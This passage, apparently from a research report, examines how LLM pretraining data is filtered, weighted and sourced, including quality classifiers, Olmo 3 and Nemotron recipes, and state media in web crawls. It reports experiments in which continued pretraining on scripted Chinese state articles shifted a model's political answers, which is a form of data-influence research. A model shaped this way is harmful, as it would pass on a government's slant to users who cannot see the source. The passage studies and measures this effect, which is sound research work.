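One study compared filters that score pages by checking which occupations' pages would remain if a developer kept only the top-scoring tenth, and which would be lost if the developer removed the bottom tenth. A filter that was neutral between occupations would put about 10 percent of each occupation's pages in each group. A filter like GPT-3's put 38 percent of the pages from news correspondents' sites in the top tenth and 33 percent of those from home inspectors' sites in the bottom tenth. A filter trained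 only on pages that Reddit users had linked to put 43 percent of game developers' pages in the top tenth. One trained only on Wikipedia favoured the pages of composers and sopranos.

These results fit how the classifiers work, because each one gives high scores to the subjects its examples cover. Individuals' pages generally did better than organisations' pages, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Geography mattered most for the English-language filters. One of them was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe, partly because the Eastern Asian pages contained local names or a second language.

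Both studies are dated because they tested filters from 2023 or earlier, one at a time, whereas developers usually apply several in a row.

### Recipes of 2025 and 2026

Newer filters use different examples of good text. The classifier in *Olmo 3* (2025), from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, learned from four collections of questions, instructions and conversations. One contains answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, and the others consist largely of exchanges with chatbots. Wikipedia is no longer among the examples. The classifier learned to distinguish these collections from ordinary web text, so it gives a page a high score if the page reads like a helpful answer.

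The Olmo team also based repetition in the corpus on quality scores instead of how often pages were copied online. They started with 252.6 billion web documents, discarded about 85 percent with simple rules on length, symbols, spam and language, and then removed copies and near-copies, leaving 9.7 billion. They noted that heavily copied pages tend to be somewhat better, but they removed the copies anyway and later repeated the pages that their classifier scored highest. In their example curve, the bottom 40 percent of pages are dropped and the top 5 percent appear seven times.

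The weight of the news agency's story about the demonstration then depends on how closely it resembles a good answer instead of how often it was reprinted. The human-rights group's bare table of names probably resembles a good answer much less than the story does.

The whole mixture has little in common with GPT-3's. Dividing the tokens in the final mixture by the tokens available gives the average number of passes:

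| Source in Olmo 3 | Available (billions) | In mixture (billions) | Share | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl web pages | 8,140 | 4,510 | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 | 805 | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Computer code | 137 | 409 | 6.89% | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 | 152 | 2.56% | 4.5 |
| arXiv papers | 21.4 | 50.8 | 0.86% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 | 2.51 | 0.04% | 0.68 |

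This recipe now repeats code and mathematics but not Wikipedia. The claim on 1,000 Wikipedia pages appears about 680 times in training. The competing claim on 5,000 web pages appears 35,000 times if all those pages are in a top tier that is used seven times, and never if they are in the tiers that the team discards.

A shorter second stage of 100 billion tokens restores some of Wikipedia's influence. Questions generated from Wikipedia make up 3 percent of that stage's text, and flashcards generated from Reddit make up 5.9 percent.

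Nvidia sorts web pages into quality tiers and gives the higher tiers more weight in its training data. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a first training phase with a diverse mixture and a second with mostly high-quality sources, with Wikipedia as the example. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) uses the same two phases, with 15 trillion tokens in the first and 5 trillion in the second. Its mixture still includes a public copy of WebText, so Reddit users' votes still influence which pages are included.

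Nvidia publishes its tiers, and other developers rely on its judgement of quality to choose what their models learn from. The recipe in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) trains on Nvidia's 553 billion high-quality tokens three times and on the 504 billion in the next tier once. It leaves out the medium tier, which holds 2,023 billion tokens, almost twice as many as the other two together.

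### Tuning the mixture to benchmarks

GenLaw's complaint that developers choose mixtures without much validation applies less to the newest recipes, because developers can now test mixtures with small experiments instead of full training runs. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) describe the method behind Olmo 3's mixture. They train many small models, each on a different mixture, and use the test results to fit a formula that predicts performance from the mixture weights. They then search for the weights with the best predicted performance. Even with models as small as 15 million parameters, the mixtures ranked in nearly the same order as with billion-parameter models.

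The quantity to minimise is an average over n test tasks:

(1/n) Σ fᵢ(p)

Here p is the list of mixture weights, and fᵢ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer on task i, divided by the answer's length. *Olmix* used 52 tasks (n = 52), covering mathematics, code and commonsense question answering. The resulting mixtures scored up to 12 percent better than one that weighted each group in proportion to its size.

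A source's weight therefore depends on how much it helps performance on these tasks. The Olmo team's method greatly increased the share of web pages about science, mathematics and software. It produced a different mixture each time the team changed the tests to emphasise question answering, mathematics or coding. A group of pages about politics, however accurate, could lose weight because it did little to raise arithmetic scores.

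Chen and colleagues aim for strong test performance, and Nvidia's recipes are meant to balance diversity and quality. Truth is not the stated target of any of these procedures. It influences them indirectly, through answer keys, which cover only the questions on the tests. The 52 tasks are unlikely to include a question about how many people died at a particular demonstration.

Nvidia comes closest with a dataset for factual recall. Its researchers extracted factual statements from Wikipedia articles and used another language model to turn each one into a question and answer. Adding these questions late in a smaller model's training raised its accuracy on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, from 40.24 to 50.16 percent. The procedure treats the Wikipedia statements as true. To the extent that the test's answer key also comes from Wikipedia, a Wikipedia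 error would count as correct in both the training data and the test, as it did with Freebase in the Google study.

### Does filtering make models know more?

Developers defend filtering by pointing to its results. Most of the raw web is duplicates, spam and boilerplate, and a filter can be useful without recognising truth if the pages it removes contain little knowledge of any kind. Some selection is also unavoidable, as Gururangan and colleagues accept.

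The published experiments partly support this defence. GPT-3's filter made the model better at predicting text from outside its training data. The Olmo team got better results from repeating the top 5 percent of pages than from using each page in the top quarter once. Their choice of web topics improved results on 41 of 54 tasks and made them slightly worse on the other 13.

However, Leo Gao found in a 2021 study, cited by Gururangan and colleagues, that aggressive use of a GPT-3-style filter lowered performance on later tasks.

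The scores in *Olmo 3* also show that a model can improve on some tests of knowledge while getting worse on others. The 7-billion-parameter version scored higher than its predecessor in mathematics (54.7, up from 41.7), coding (30.7, up from 10.4) and multiple-choice questions outside science and technology (78.2, up from 75.2). But when it had to produce the answer itself, its score fell from 70.8 to 60.4 on Jeopardy quiz questions and from 37.4 to 32.6 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The larger version also scored 2.4 points lower than its predecessor on Natural Questions. The two generations differ in more than their filters and mixtures, so the new recipe may not be the only cause. Still, the declines are a reason to doubt that better selection raises factual knowledge in general.

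The defence is strongest for subjects like mathematics, where the answers are undisputed and the developers look for improvement. It barely applies to claims on which sources disagree, because the tests contain only questions with agreed answers. A filter could raise every test score and still keep the ministry's figure while removing the group's list.

### The political content of the result

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) measured political leaning, a property that none of these recipes is designed to control. They took random samples from the training data of three open model families and had two language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

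About 5.4 percent of documents in the pretraining data had a political leaning, and left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.66 and 2.55 to 1. In the post-training data for Olmo 3, only about 2.5 percent of documents were political, but the ratios were higher, at 6.28 and 4.46 to 1. The labelling models missed left-leaning news articles more often than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger.

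The researchers then asked the models to agree or disagree with 239 policy statements, in 72 versions each and 30 times per version. They grouped the answers under eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare, and compared them with the stances in the training documents. The average correlation was 0.88.

Each correlation rests on only eight points, one per issue, so the evidence that models take their politics from their corpora is weaker than it looks. The pretraining corpora also resemble one another closely, with an average correlation of 0.96 between their stances, so a model's answers would probably match another model's corpus almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues make no causal claim, and researchers would have to change the data and retrain the models to test one.

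Although the developers filtered and mixed their data differently, all the corpora leaned the same way on every issue, with the strength of the leaning varying on some. Filtering and mixing seem to have had limited effect on a leaning that was already in the available text. The ratios don't measure accuracy, since a left-leaning or right-leaning document can be true or false.

### Buying text that the web doesn't supply

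A mixture weight can multiply only the text a developer has. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection limited to public-domain and openly licensed text, shows how little news is available on those terms. In the final phase of training for Comma, the model built on it, each news article counted twice, but news still made up only 0.33 percent of the text.

Developers who want more text can license it. Reddit licenses its forum posts, and publishers such as the Associated Press and News Corp have licensed news to OpenAI. A licence gives a developer access to a source even if that source blocks crawlers, but the developer still decides how to filter the text and how often to repeat it in training. Publishers with nothing to sell, or nobody to negotiate for them, cannot get their text included this way.

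Some of the newest purchases involve text that was never public. In August 2026, Google won a bankruptcy auction for the internal records of Spirit Airlines, an American carrier that shut down in May. Google paid $10 million, and the next-highest bidder, the hiring platform Mercor, offered $7.5 million, according to Bomey (2026), in *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents*. The records include about 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams chats, along with audits, presentations and financial databases. Google said the data could help improve its products and AI models.

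The flight attendants' union sued, and 121 federal lawmakers criticised the sale. Google then agreed to leave out health data, drug-test results, and safety and disciplinary records, and to let an independent assessor review the data after identifying details were removed. The union withdrew its objection on November 9, and a judge approved the sale on November 17 (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google*).

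The people who wrote the messages got a source choice changed before training began, which is rare. They could do this because a bankruptcy sale needs a court's approval, whereas a developer can reweight a website without anyone's approval. The exclusions protect the employees but also limit what a model can learn about the airline. Without the safety and disciplinary files, much of what it learns about things that went wrong at Spirit will have to come from everyday emails and chats.

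## Corpus studies: state-controlled media in training data

None of the published recipes sets a weight for state media, the news outlets that governments own, run or heavily influence. These outlets still have a weight in training because they publish a great deal, rarely charge readers, and have their text copied by other sites. State media is the best-documented case of a source weight that nobody chose, because researchers have now measured the result in several ways.

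The term covers both public broadcasters with editorial independence, such as the BBC, and state-controlled media, such as Russia's RT, where a government controls the editorial line.

### State media in web crawls

In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two public training corpora of filtered Common Crawl pages. They took their outlets from State Media Monitor, a database that rates each outlet's funding, ownership and editorial control, and extracted every page they could find from those outlets' websites. This gave them 118 million articles in 114 languages. The researchers merged the database's seven levels of control into two, controlled and independent.

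Controlled outlets' share of the state media pages in English rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent by June 2025. Much of the rise came in two bursts, one of them in autumn 2016, when the share went from 36 to 60 percent between two crawls about a month apart. The number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled between those crawls. Governments are unlikely to have doubled their output in a month, so the crawler had probably started to visit different pages.

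The later burst, in 2024 and 2025, had another cause. Pages from independent outlets fell several-fold while pages from controlled outlets changed far less, and Li and colleagues conclude that independent publishers had opted out of crawling. Losing independent pages can raise the controlled share on its own. If a crawl has 60 controlled pages and 40 independent ones, losing 35 of the independent pages raises the controlled share from 60 to 92 percent.

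State media as a whole made up only 0.36 percent of English web pages in 2013, about 0.6 percent in early 2017 and 0.19 percent in 2025. Combined with the shares above, these figures imply that controlled outlets rose from about 0.14 to 0.18 percent of all English pages between 2013 and 2025, while independent ones fell from 0.22 to 0.01 percent. The main change is that public broadcasters have nearly disappeared from the crawls. The percentages would be higher among news pages alone, which the researchers did not count separately.

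The counts also depend on how outlets are labeled. In 2025, State Media Monitor moved the U.S. Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, from independent to controlled. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 ratings to every year, so a Voice of America report from 2013 counts as controlled. The agency accounts for about 9.2 million of the English pages, more than the 8.3 million from all of Russia's state media. With the 2022 ratings, the controlled share rises from 33 to 82 percent instead of from 39 to 93. The trend holds with either set of ratings, but the exact percentages don't mean much. Al Jazeera also counts as controlled, and the researchers don't judge any outlet's accuracy.

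Repeated articles also carry more weight in training. FineWeb's developers remove duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, because models trained on a fully deduplicated corpus performed worse. An unchanged article therefore enters the corpus again each time the crawler returns to it. The 79 million English articles come from 21 million web addresses, an average of 3.8 copies per address. Whether this favours state media depends on how often other pages recur, but Li and colleagues note that state media articles tend to stay unchanged.

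### Languages with little other text

The share of state media is much larger in some languages than in English. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

| Language | State media (% of all pages) | Controlled (% of state media) | Controlled (% of all pages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8 | 58.5 | 10.4 |
| Turkmen | 8.3 | 62.8 | 5.2 |
| Belarusian | 7.8 | 59.9 | 4.7 |
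| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0 | 95.5 | 6.7 |
| Khmer | 6.8 | 85.1 | 5.8 |
| Arabic | 5.3 | 83.3 | 4.4 |
| Turkish | 3.4 | 91.4 | 3.1 |
| Russian | 1.0 | 94.0 | 0.9 |
| Chinese | 0.2 | 74.8 | 0.15 |

State-controlled outlets supply about a tenth of the Uyghur pages, more than fifty times their share in English. The true figure could be higher, because many of the other Uyghur state media pages come from outlets without a rating. The Uyghur corpus has only 166,000 pages, so a few outlets that publish often can supply a large part of it. Independent public broadcasters supply a large part of the pages in Nynorsk, Māori and Scottish Gaelic.

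The label doesn't show which government is behind a page. Radio Free Asia, which has long had a Uyghur service, now counts as state-controlled, so the Uyghur figure may combine Chinese state outlets with one of their main American critics.

### Sites that block crawlers

Li and colleagues inferred the opt-outs from falling page counts and did not read the sites' robots.txt files. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues did read such files for *Consent in Crisis* (2024), a study for the Data Provenance Initiative, which audits training datasets. They already described a "rapid decline" of the text that websites leave open to AI developers.

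*Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) compares the robots.txt files of reputable news sites with those of misinformation sites. Among sites with such a file, 60.0 percent of the reputable ones completely disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 percent of the misinformation sites. Between September 2023 and May 2025, the reputable sites disallowed more and more crawlers, while the share of misinformation sites disallowing any stayed below 10 percent.

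This pattern fits Li and colleagues' explanation but doesn't prove it. Misinformation sites and state media are different groups. FineWeb also depends on Common Crawl's own crawler, so a newspaper that blocks only OpenAI's GPTBot stays in the corpus.

Paywalls have a similar effect on search. The think tank FDD (2026) argues that assistants often send users to state media because it is free to read, whereas prominent Western outlets charge readers, and most block AI companies' crawlers unless the companies pay to license their content.

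Nobody chose the combined effect of these explicit opt-outs. An editor who blocks crawlers to protect the paper's work from unpaid use also raises the relative weight of outlets whose owners are happy to give their articles away. The effect is greatest for recent events, because a developer who trains on every crawl since 2013 still has the independent pages from before the blocks. If the demonstration took place in 2025, the ministry's figure of 12 deaths may be almost the only one in the newest crawls.

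### Retrieval from state media

Governments also differ greatly in how much they publish for foreign readers. After removing duplicates, Li and colleagues had 215,984 English articles from Russian-controlled outlets and 4,066 from Ukrainian ones. The Russian outlets supplied 95 to 99 percent of the factual statements on most topics about Crimea. Where both sides covered an event, their accounts could differ by a single word, such as whether Crimea "rejoined Russia" or Russia "annexed" it.

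The researchers then tested what happens when a model reads such articles before it answers. Four models had to choose which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, in 720 questions asked in the claimants' languages and in English. In one setting, the system searched only the state media of the country whose language the question used. In another, it searched the state media of all the claimants together. The researchers also compared articles in English, aimed mostly at foreigners, with articles in local languages.

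The researchers compared how often answers agreed with Wikipedia when the question was in the language of the country that controls the territory and when it was in another claimant's language. They measured bias as the percentage by which the first rate exceeded the second, so rates of 80 and 40 percent would give a bias of 100 percent. Bias exceeded 100 percent for two of the models, Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R, when they were given only one country's articles in English. Those articles may be more partisan than the domestic ones, or the models may be more likely to adopt a position presented in English. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

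Pooling the claimants' media made the answers more consistent across languages, but those answers also agreed with Wikipedia least often. Overall, state media lowered agreement with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 settings, raised it in 2 and left it about the same in 6. Retrieval from Wikipedia raised agreement in 7 of 8 settings.

Li and colleagues call this agreement factuality, but the comparison favours Wikipedia because a system that retrieves Wikipedia articles is given the text its answers are scored against. The result for bias is more convincing, since it compares a model's answers across languages. The researchers tested four models from 2024 and left newer ones to later work. A commercial search engine would also seldom return only one government's outlets, although in a language like Uyghur there might be few others to return.

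### Official text on the Chinese web

In the table above, state media accounts for only 0.2 percent of Chinese pages. That count includes only pages from the outlets' own websites, so it misses copies on other sites. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched for the text itself. Their *Nature* paper combines six studies, ranging from the contents of a corpus to the answers of commercial models.

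One study compared two sets of what it calls state-coordinated media with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training corpus. The first set contains 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to scripts from China's central authorities. The second contains 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought.

The comparison used sequences of five words. If two documents contain a and b different sequences and have s of them in common, their similarity is roughly

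s / √(a × b)

The threshold for a match was a score of 0.2, which two documents with 500 sequences each would reach by sharing 100. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, and judged that 86 and 95 percent of the pairs involved copying, either from one document to the other or from a common source.

Over 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent, matched. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3.3 to 24 percent depending on the search term. The rate for pages about football or the weather was near the average.

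The researchers point out that this is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. That ratio overstates the relative influence of official text, because they counted such text wherever it appeared but counted Wikipedia's text only on Wikipedia's own site. When they searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way, 0.13 percent of the corpus matched, and the ratio fell to about 12.

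Only 12.2 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain. The ten sites with the most matches include a site for reading fiction and the websites of a biotech company and a machinery manufacturer. Some outlets must carry the government's scripts, but Waight and colleagues think the matches more often come from standard official phrases spreading across the Chinese internet.

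A match shows that a page shares official wording, but the page may not support the government. For example, a critic's page could match because it quotes a party resolution at length. Most of the matching pages contain only passages of overlapping text. A count of documents also cannot show that any model learned from them.

### Phrases that commercial models remember

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training corpora, so the researchers tested whether the models had memorised phrases from the state-coordinated articles. They picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished the state-coordinated articles, and about as many that were typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and compared its continuation with the rest. They counted a phrase as memorised if less than 40 percent of the characters had to change to turn the continuation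 into the original text.

The five models, versions of GPT and Claude, completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the official phrases. This was at least as high as their rate for the ordinary phrases, which include disclaimers that websites repeat word for word. Their training data therefore probably included official text. But the researchers chose phrases that models were likely to memorise, so the percentages don't show how much of the training data was official text or which sites it came from.

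### From training text to answers

Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters that had been trained on very little Chinese. They trained separate versions on scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled outlets on similar topics, and ordinary Chinese web pages. They then gave every version the same English post-training and asked it 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's answer.

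After the model was trained on 6,400 scripted articles, its new answer was more favourable to the government almost 80 percent of the time. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model replied that it is. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model replied that China is a democratic country. After the same number of ordinary web pages, it still answered that China is autocratic. Across all the questions, all three sets made the answers more favourable to the government, and the scripted articles had the largest effect. The effect was strongest in Chinese, but it also appeared in Japanese and, more weakly, in Korean, which share some written characters with Chinese.

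This is the only one of the six studies in which the researchers controlled the training data, so it gives the best evidence of cause. It is weaker evidence about the size of the effect in a commercial model, because the scripted articles came last in pretraining and recent training data tends to influence models more. The researchers got similar results with Llama 3.1, but they write that they don't know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training.

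Outsiders can test how training data affects a commercial model, without retraining it, by asking it the same question in two languages. If Chinese answers depend more on Chinese training text, they should be more favourable to the Chinese government than English ones. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 about leaders, institutions and political systems in Chinese and in English, then translated the answers so that the nine research assistants judging them couldn't tell which was which. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese question as more favourable 75.3 percent of the time when the subject was China, and 52.8 percent of the time when it wasn't.

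When language models judged the answers, the figure for China was 72.6 percent for GPT-3.5 and 84.0 percent for the larger GPT-4o. It was 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet and 88.2 percent for the larger Claude Opus. Asking in Chinese also tended to produce more favorable answers about Russia and North Korea, but there was no clear pattern for Britain and the United States, so the models aren't simply more positive about everything in Chinese.

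Comparing Chinese and English answers can't separate the effect of official text from other differences between the languages. Many Chinese people write favourably about their country without being told to, and censors remove criticism that might have balanced the official version. Companies may also train their models to handle political questions differently in each language. The English answer isn't a neutral standard, so the difference between the answers doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

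The researchers had written those questions themselves, so they repeated the test with questions from real people. They used 822 ChatGPT prompts and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all of which mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese. This shows that the gap appears with ordinary wording, but not that it changed anyone's opinion. Half the political prompts in a related sample asked ChatGPT to write something, such as a school essay, so some of the slant may end up in text that other people read.

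Finally, the researchers looked beyond China to 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the world's speakers of its national language. They chose these countries so that one government would have a large influence on text in each language. They asked about 134 questions per country, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index. The lower a country's press freedom, the more the answers in its own language tended to favour its government.

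This is a correlation across 37 countries, and countries with little press freedom differ from the others in many ways, including wealth and how much text they put online. The trend did not appear when the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages. This rules out the possibility that answers are simply more positive in the languages of countries with little press freedom. The result doesn't cover English, Arabic or Spanish, because their speakers are spread over too many countries.

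Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each study on its own has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of media best explains all six. They make a good case for the existence and direction of an influence, but its size in any commercial model remains unknown.

### Newer models

The paper spent almost a year and a half in review, and by the time it appeared, companies had retired most of the models in it. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* explains that the researchers therefore reran the analyses on models current in 2026 and published the results on a companion site.

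*Model Audit*, the site's page on the Chinese-English comparison, covers nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All nine still answered more favourably about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The new version excludes any question that a model refused in either language, which removes almost a quarter of the questions for Gemini 3.1 Pro and for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. The original study included refusals, which usually lost the comparison to a real answer.

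DeepSeek V4 Pro had a small gap between languages, with the Chinese answer winning 59 percent of the time, but only because its English answers were already very favourable. *Cross-Model Audit* therefore also compares the models with each other, and ranks DeepSeek V4 Pro most favourable to China in both languages. A test that only compares languages would miss a model with the same slant in all of them. A company could also close the gap without removing any official text from the training data, for instance by translating every question into English first.

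The pattern across countries also persists in *Cross-National Audit*, with the same change in how refusals count. *Memorization Evidence* reports that newer and larger models complete more of the official phrases, but part of that increase may come from changes in the test. The newer models were told to continue the text without comment and could write up to four times as much. The scoring also now accepts a match anywhere in the reply, so a longer reply has more chances to match.

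### Excluding outlets by domain

A developer who doesn't want this influence can remove the outlets. The Latvian company Tilde did so for TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages. Its training data came partly from CulturaX and FineWeb-2, the corpora in which Waight and Li and their colleagues had found state media. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) explain in *TildeOpen LLM* that they used lists of web domains that authorities in the EU have banned for spreading propaganda and disinformation. They cite Latvia's National Electronic Mass Media Council, which restricts access to such sites.

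In the Chinese data, removing every government and news domain that Waight and colleagues identified would delete 12.2 percent of the documents that match official text, or about 380,000, and leave 2.7 million. It would also delete 7.64 percent of all the Chinese documents, about 14.5 million, so only one deleted document in 38 would contain the matching text. A narrower list would delete fewer unrelated documents but miss more of the matching ones. The researchers may have missed some official sites, and Russian propaganda may spread differently, so these figures are only a rough guide to what a list of domains can achieve for Tilde.

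After applying the lists, Tilde's team still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the Russian text. They used an algorithm to sort the Russian documents into 200 topics based on which words occur together, then deleted the documents in topics whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT matters. This removed about 5 percent of the Russian documents.

Deleting by topic catches copies on unlisted sites, but it doesn't take into account who wrote a page or whether it is true. It also deletes an independent Russian journalist's report on the war along with the propaganda. If the demonstration's records were in Russian and fell under one of these topics, Tilde's filter would discard both the human-rights group's list of 74 names and the ministry's statement. The benchmarks for the finished base model cover grammar, reading comprehension and general knowledge, so they don't show whether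 the filter changed the model's answers about Ukraine.

There are still good reasons to exclude official text. Pretraining counts each surviving copy of a government script separately, even though they all come from one source. Newspaper readers can see who the publisher is and take that into account, but users of an assistant get the same claim without the publisher's name. Waight and colleagues compare this to laundering. Including everything isn't neutral either when independent publishers are withdrawing their text and state-controlled ones are not. A published list of banned domains at least makes the choice explicit and lets outsiders check it.

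Critics can object that a developer who adopts a government's list lets that government judge sources for the model. European authorities ban sites under their own laws and for their own security, and the model's users elsewhere have no say in those decisions. The same method would let a developer in another country exclude every outlet its government has banned, including independent ones. Supporters can reply that a ban with stated reasons, open to court review, deserves more trust than a censor's order. The distinction is fair, but it concerns how a state reached its decision, and a lawfully banned outlet can still publish true reports.

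A developer could use an independent rating, such as State Media Monitor's, rather than rely on a state. Excluding everything it rates as controlled would have removed Al Jazeera and, after the change in 2025, Voice of America's entire archive. It would also have removed about a tenth of the Uyghur pages, including any routine facts in them.

Some official text is also accurate and useful. In a smaller test, Waight and colleagues found signs that public-health agencies influence models' answers about vaccine schedules in much the same way. And removing official text can't supply what censors kept people from publishing. A developer has to find and add independent sources, which is harder than deleting a list of domains.

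Lists based on European bans also omit most other controlled media. In FineWeb-2, 3.1 percent of the Hungarian pages come from state media, nearly all of it controlled, but Hungary is an EU member, so its national outlets are unlikely to be on such a list. For Serbian, the share is 5 to 7 percent depending on the script, also nearly all controlled. Tilde repeated its Serbian text more than twice in training to make up for the shortage. Unless another filter removed them, the controlled outlets' articles were repeated too.

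## Training experiments: whether models learn which sources to believe

Filters, mixture weights and copying determine how often a model sees a source's text. A model might also learn during training to give more weight to some sources' claims than to others'. If a publisher's claims usually agree with the rest of the corpus, they help the model predict other text, and the model might come to absorb that publisher's later claims more readily. This weighting would exist only in the model's parameters, and nobody would have chosen it.

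Corpus studies can't establish whether models learn which sources to believe, because real publishers differ in style, subject and popularity as well as in accuracy. Researchers have therefore trained models on artificial sources and facts, which lets them control how often each source is right.

### Learning from a source's record

The first clear demonstration came in 2023, when a team led from Cambridge released an early version of *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024). The researchers started with Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and six facts, such as occupation and nationality, about each of 4,000 famous people. They replaced each name with a random string, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and trained the model on questions and answers that used these strings. The training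 data also included definitions that linked a string to a person. Each definition began with one of two tags, also random strings, which represented two sources.

In the first stage of training, definitions with one tag always fitted the answers, while those with the other tag never did. A definition with the second tag might identify "abc" as Socrates when the correct answer about abc's home was the United Kingdom. Each tag covered about 1,000 people. In the second stage, the model read definitions of new people, about 320 for each tag, with no questions or answers. Nothing in this stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently.

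The researchers then asked about the new people and graded the answers as if all the new definitions were true. On average over 20 runs with fresh tags and strings, the model did better on people whose definitions had the reliable tag, though the researchers call the differences "small but significant". The gap was wider when they asked directly for the name behind a string. Because the tags had no meaning of their own, the difference must have come from the first stage. Ordinary training had changed how much the model learned from each source, which the researchers call implicit meta-learning.

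Among Pythia models of different sizes, the effect became noticeable at one billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. The task may explain part of this, since a model can detect a wrong definition only if it has already learned the relevant facts, such as that Socrates didn't live in the United Kingdom. The same effect appeared in three other model families, and a weak version appeared in a tiny model trained from scratch on number puzzles.

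The team also gave the model new definitions with a third tag that it had never seen. When they asked for the names directly, the model did better on these than on definitions with the reliable tag. A source with a perfect record should be trusted more than an unknown one, and the researchers write that they can't explain this result. When they combined the two stages into one, the model did better on definitions with the reliable tag. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that a model can learn to tell a reliable source from an unreliable one, but weaker evidence that it learns to trust a reliable source more than an unknown one.

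A source's good record can also make a model more likely to absorb its false claims. In another version of the experiment, 95 percent of the definitions with the reliable tag were right and 95 percent of those with the unreliable tag were wrong. The model absorbed the reliable source's few false definitions more than the unreliable source's few true ones. In the same way, if a state news agency reports football scores and exchange rates accurately, a model could become more likely to believe its death tolls, even false ones.

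The model probably doesn't look up a source's record when it answers. After the first stage, the researchers trained a simple classifier to detect from the model's internal activity which tag had introduced a string, and with the usual word order it failed. They found more support for an explanation based on gradients, the directions in which training adjusts the parameters. After the first stage, a definition with the reliable tag moved the parameters in a direction closer to the one that would teach the matching answers. If this explanation is right, the tag affects how much the model learns from a definition but leaves no label that an auditor could read afterwards. The researchers don't regard the mechanism as settled.

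"Reliable" in this experiment means consistent with the other training data. In the example of the demonstration, a model that judged sources by their consistency might discount the human-rights group because it disagrees with the other training data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise a similar concern about conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings that are widespread enough to look consistent.

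### Web addresses as labels

A web page's address could serve the same purpose as the tags, but developers usually discard it before training. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) placed the site's domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document during the first 90 percent of training. They left it out for the last 10 percent so that the model would also work without it. In this method, which they call MeCo, the model is trained to predict only the document's text, not the domain.

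A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 across ten tests, compared with 55.7 for a model trained normally on the same amount of text. Normal training needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so adding addresses cut the data needed by a third. Scores also improved at the other sizes tested, from 600 million to 8 billion parameters. The final stage without addresses was necessary. A model that saw an address before every document throughout training scored 28.8 on a set of hard science questions when tested without an address, while the normal model scored 42.7.

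Users could also steer the trained model by putting a web address before a question. On a test of everyday knowledge, the model scored 54.7 with no address, 60.9 with the address of a trivia site and 53.6 with that of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. The researchers also made up a suitable address for each of their ten tests, such as factquizmaster.com. These raised the average score from 56.7 to 57.2, but made almost no difference to a model trained without addresses. *KoCo* (2026) reports a larger gain of 0.97 points from written descriptions of the type of source and content.

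An invented site has no record of accuracy, so the model must have been responding to the words in its name. The steering results therefore show that the model associates certain kinds of addresses with certain kinds of text, but not that it has learned which sites are right when they disagree. The tests contain only questions with agreed answers.

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) limits the claim about faster learning. In its experiments, models with 1.5 billion parameters were trained on 100 billion tokens. Training with full web addresses raised the average score from 46.7 to 47.8 when the prompt contained five worked examples, but only from 46.7 to 46.9 when it contained none. Fan and colleagues also tried MeCo and found no gain, possibly because their data, models and tests differed from those of Gao and colleagues. The exact size of the gain that Gao and colleagues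 reported is also uncertain because they trained only one model for each comparison.

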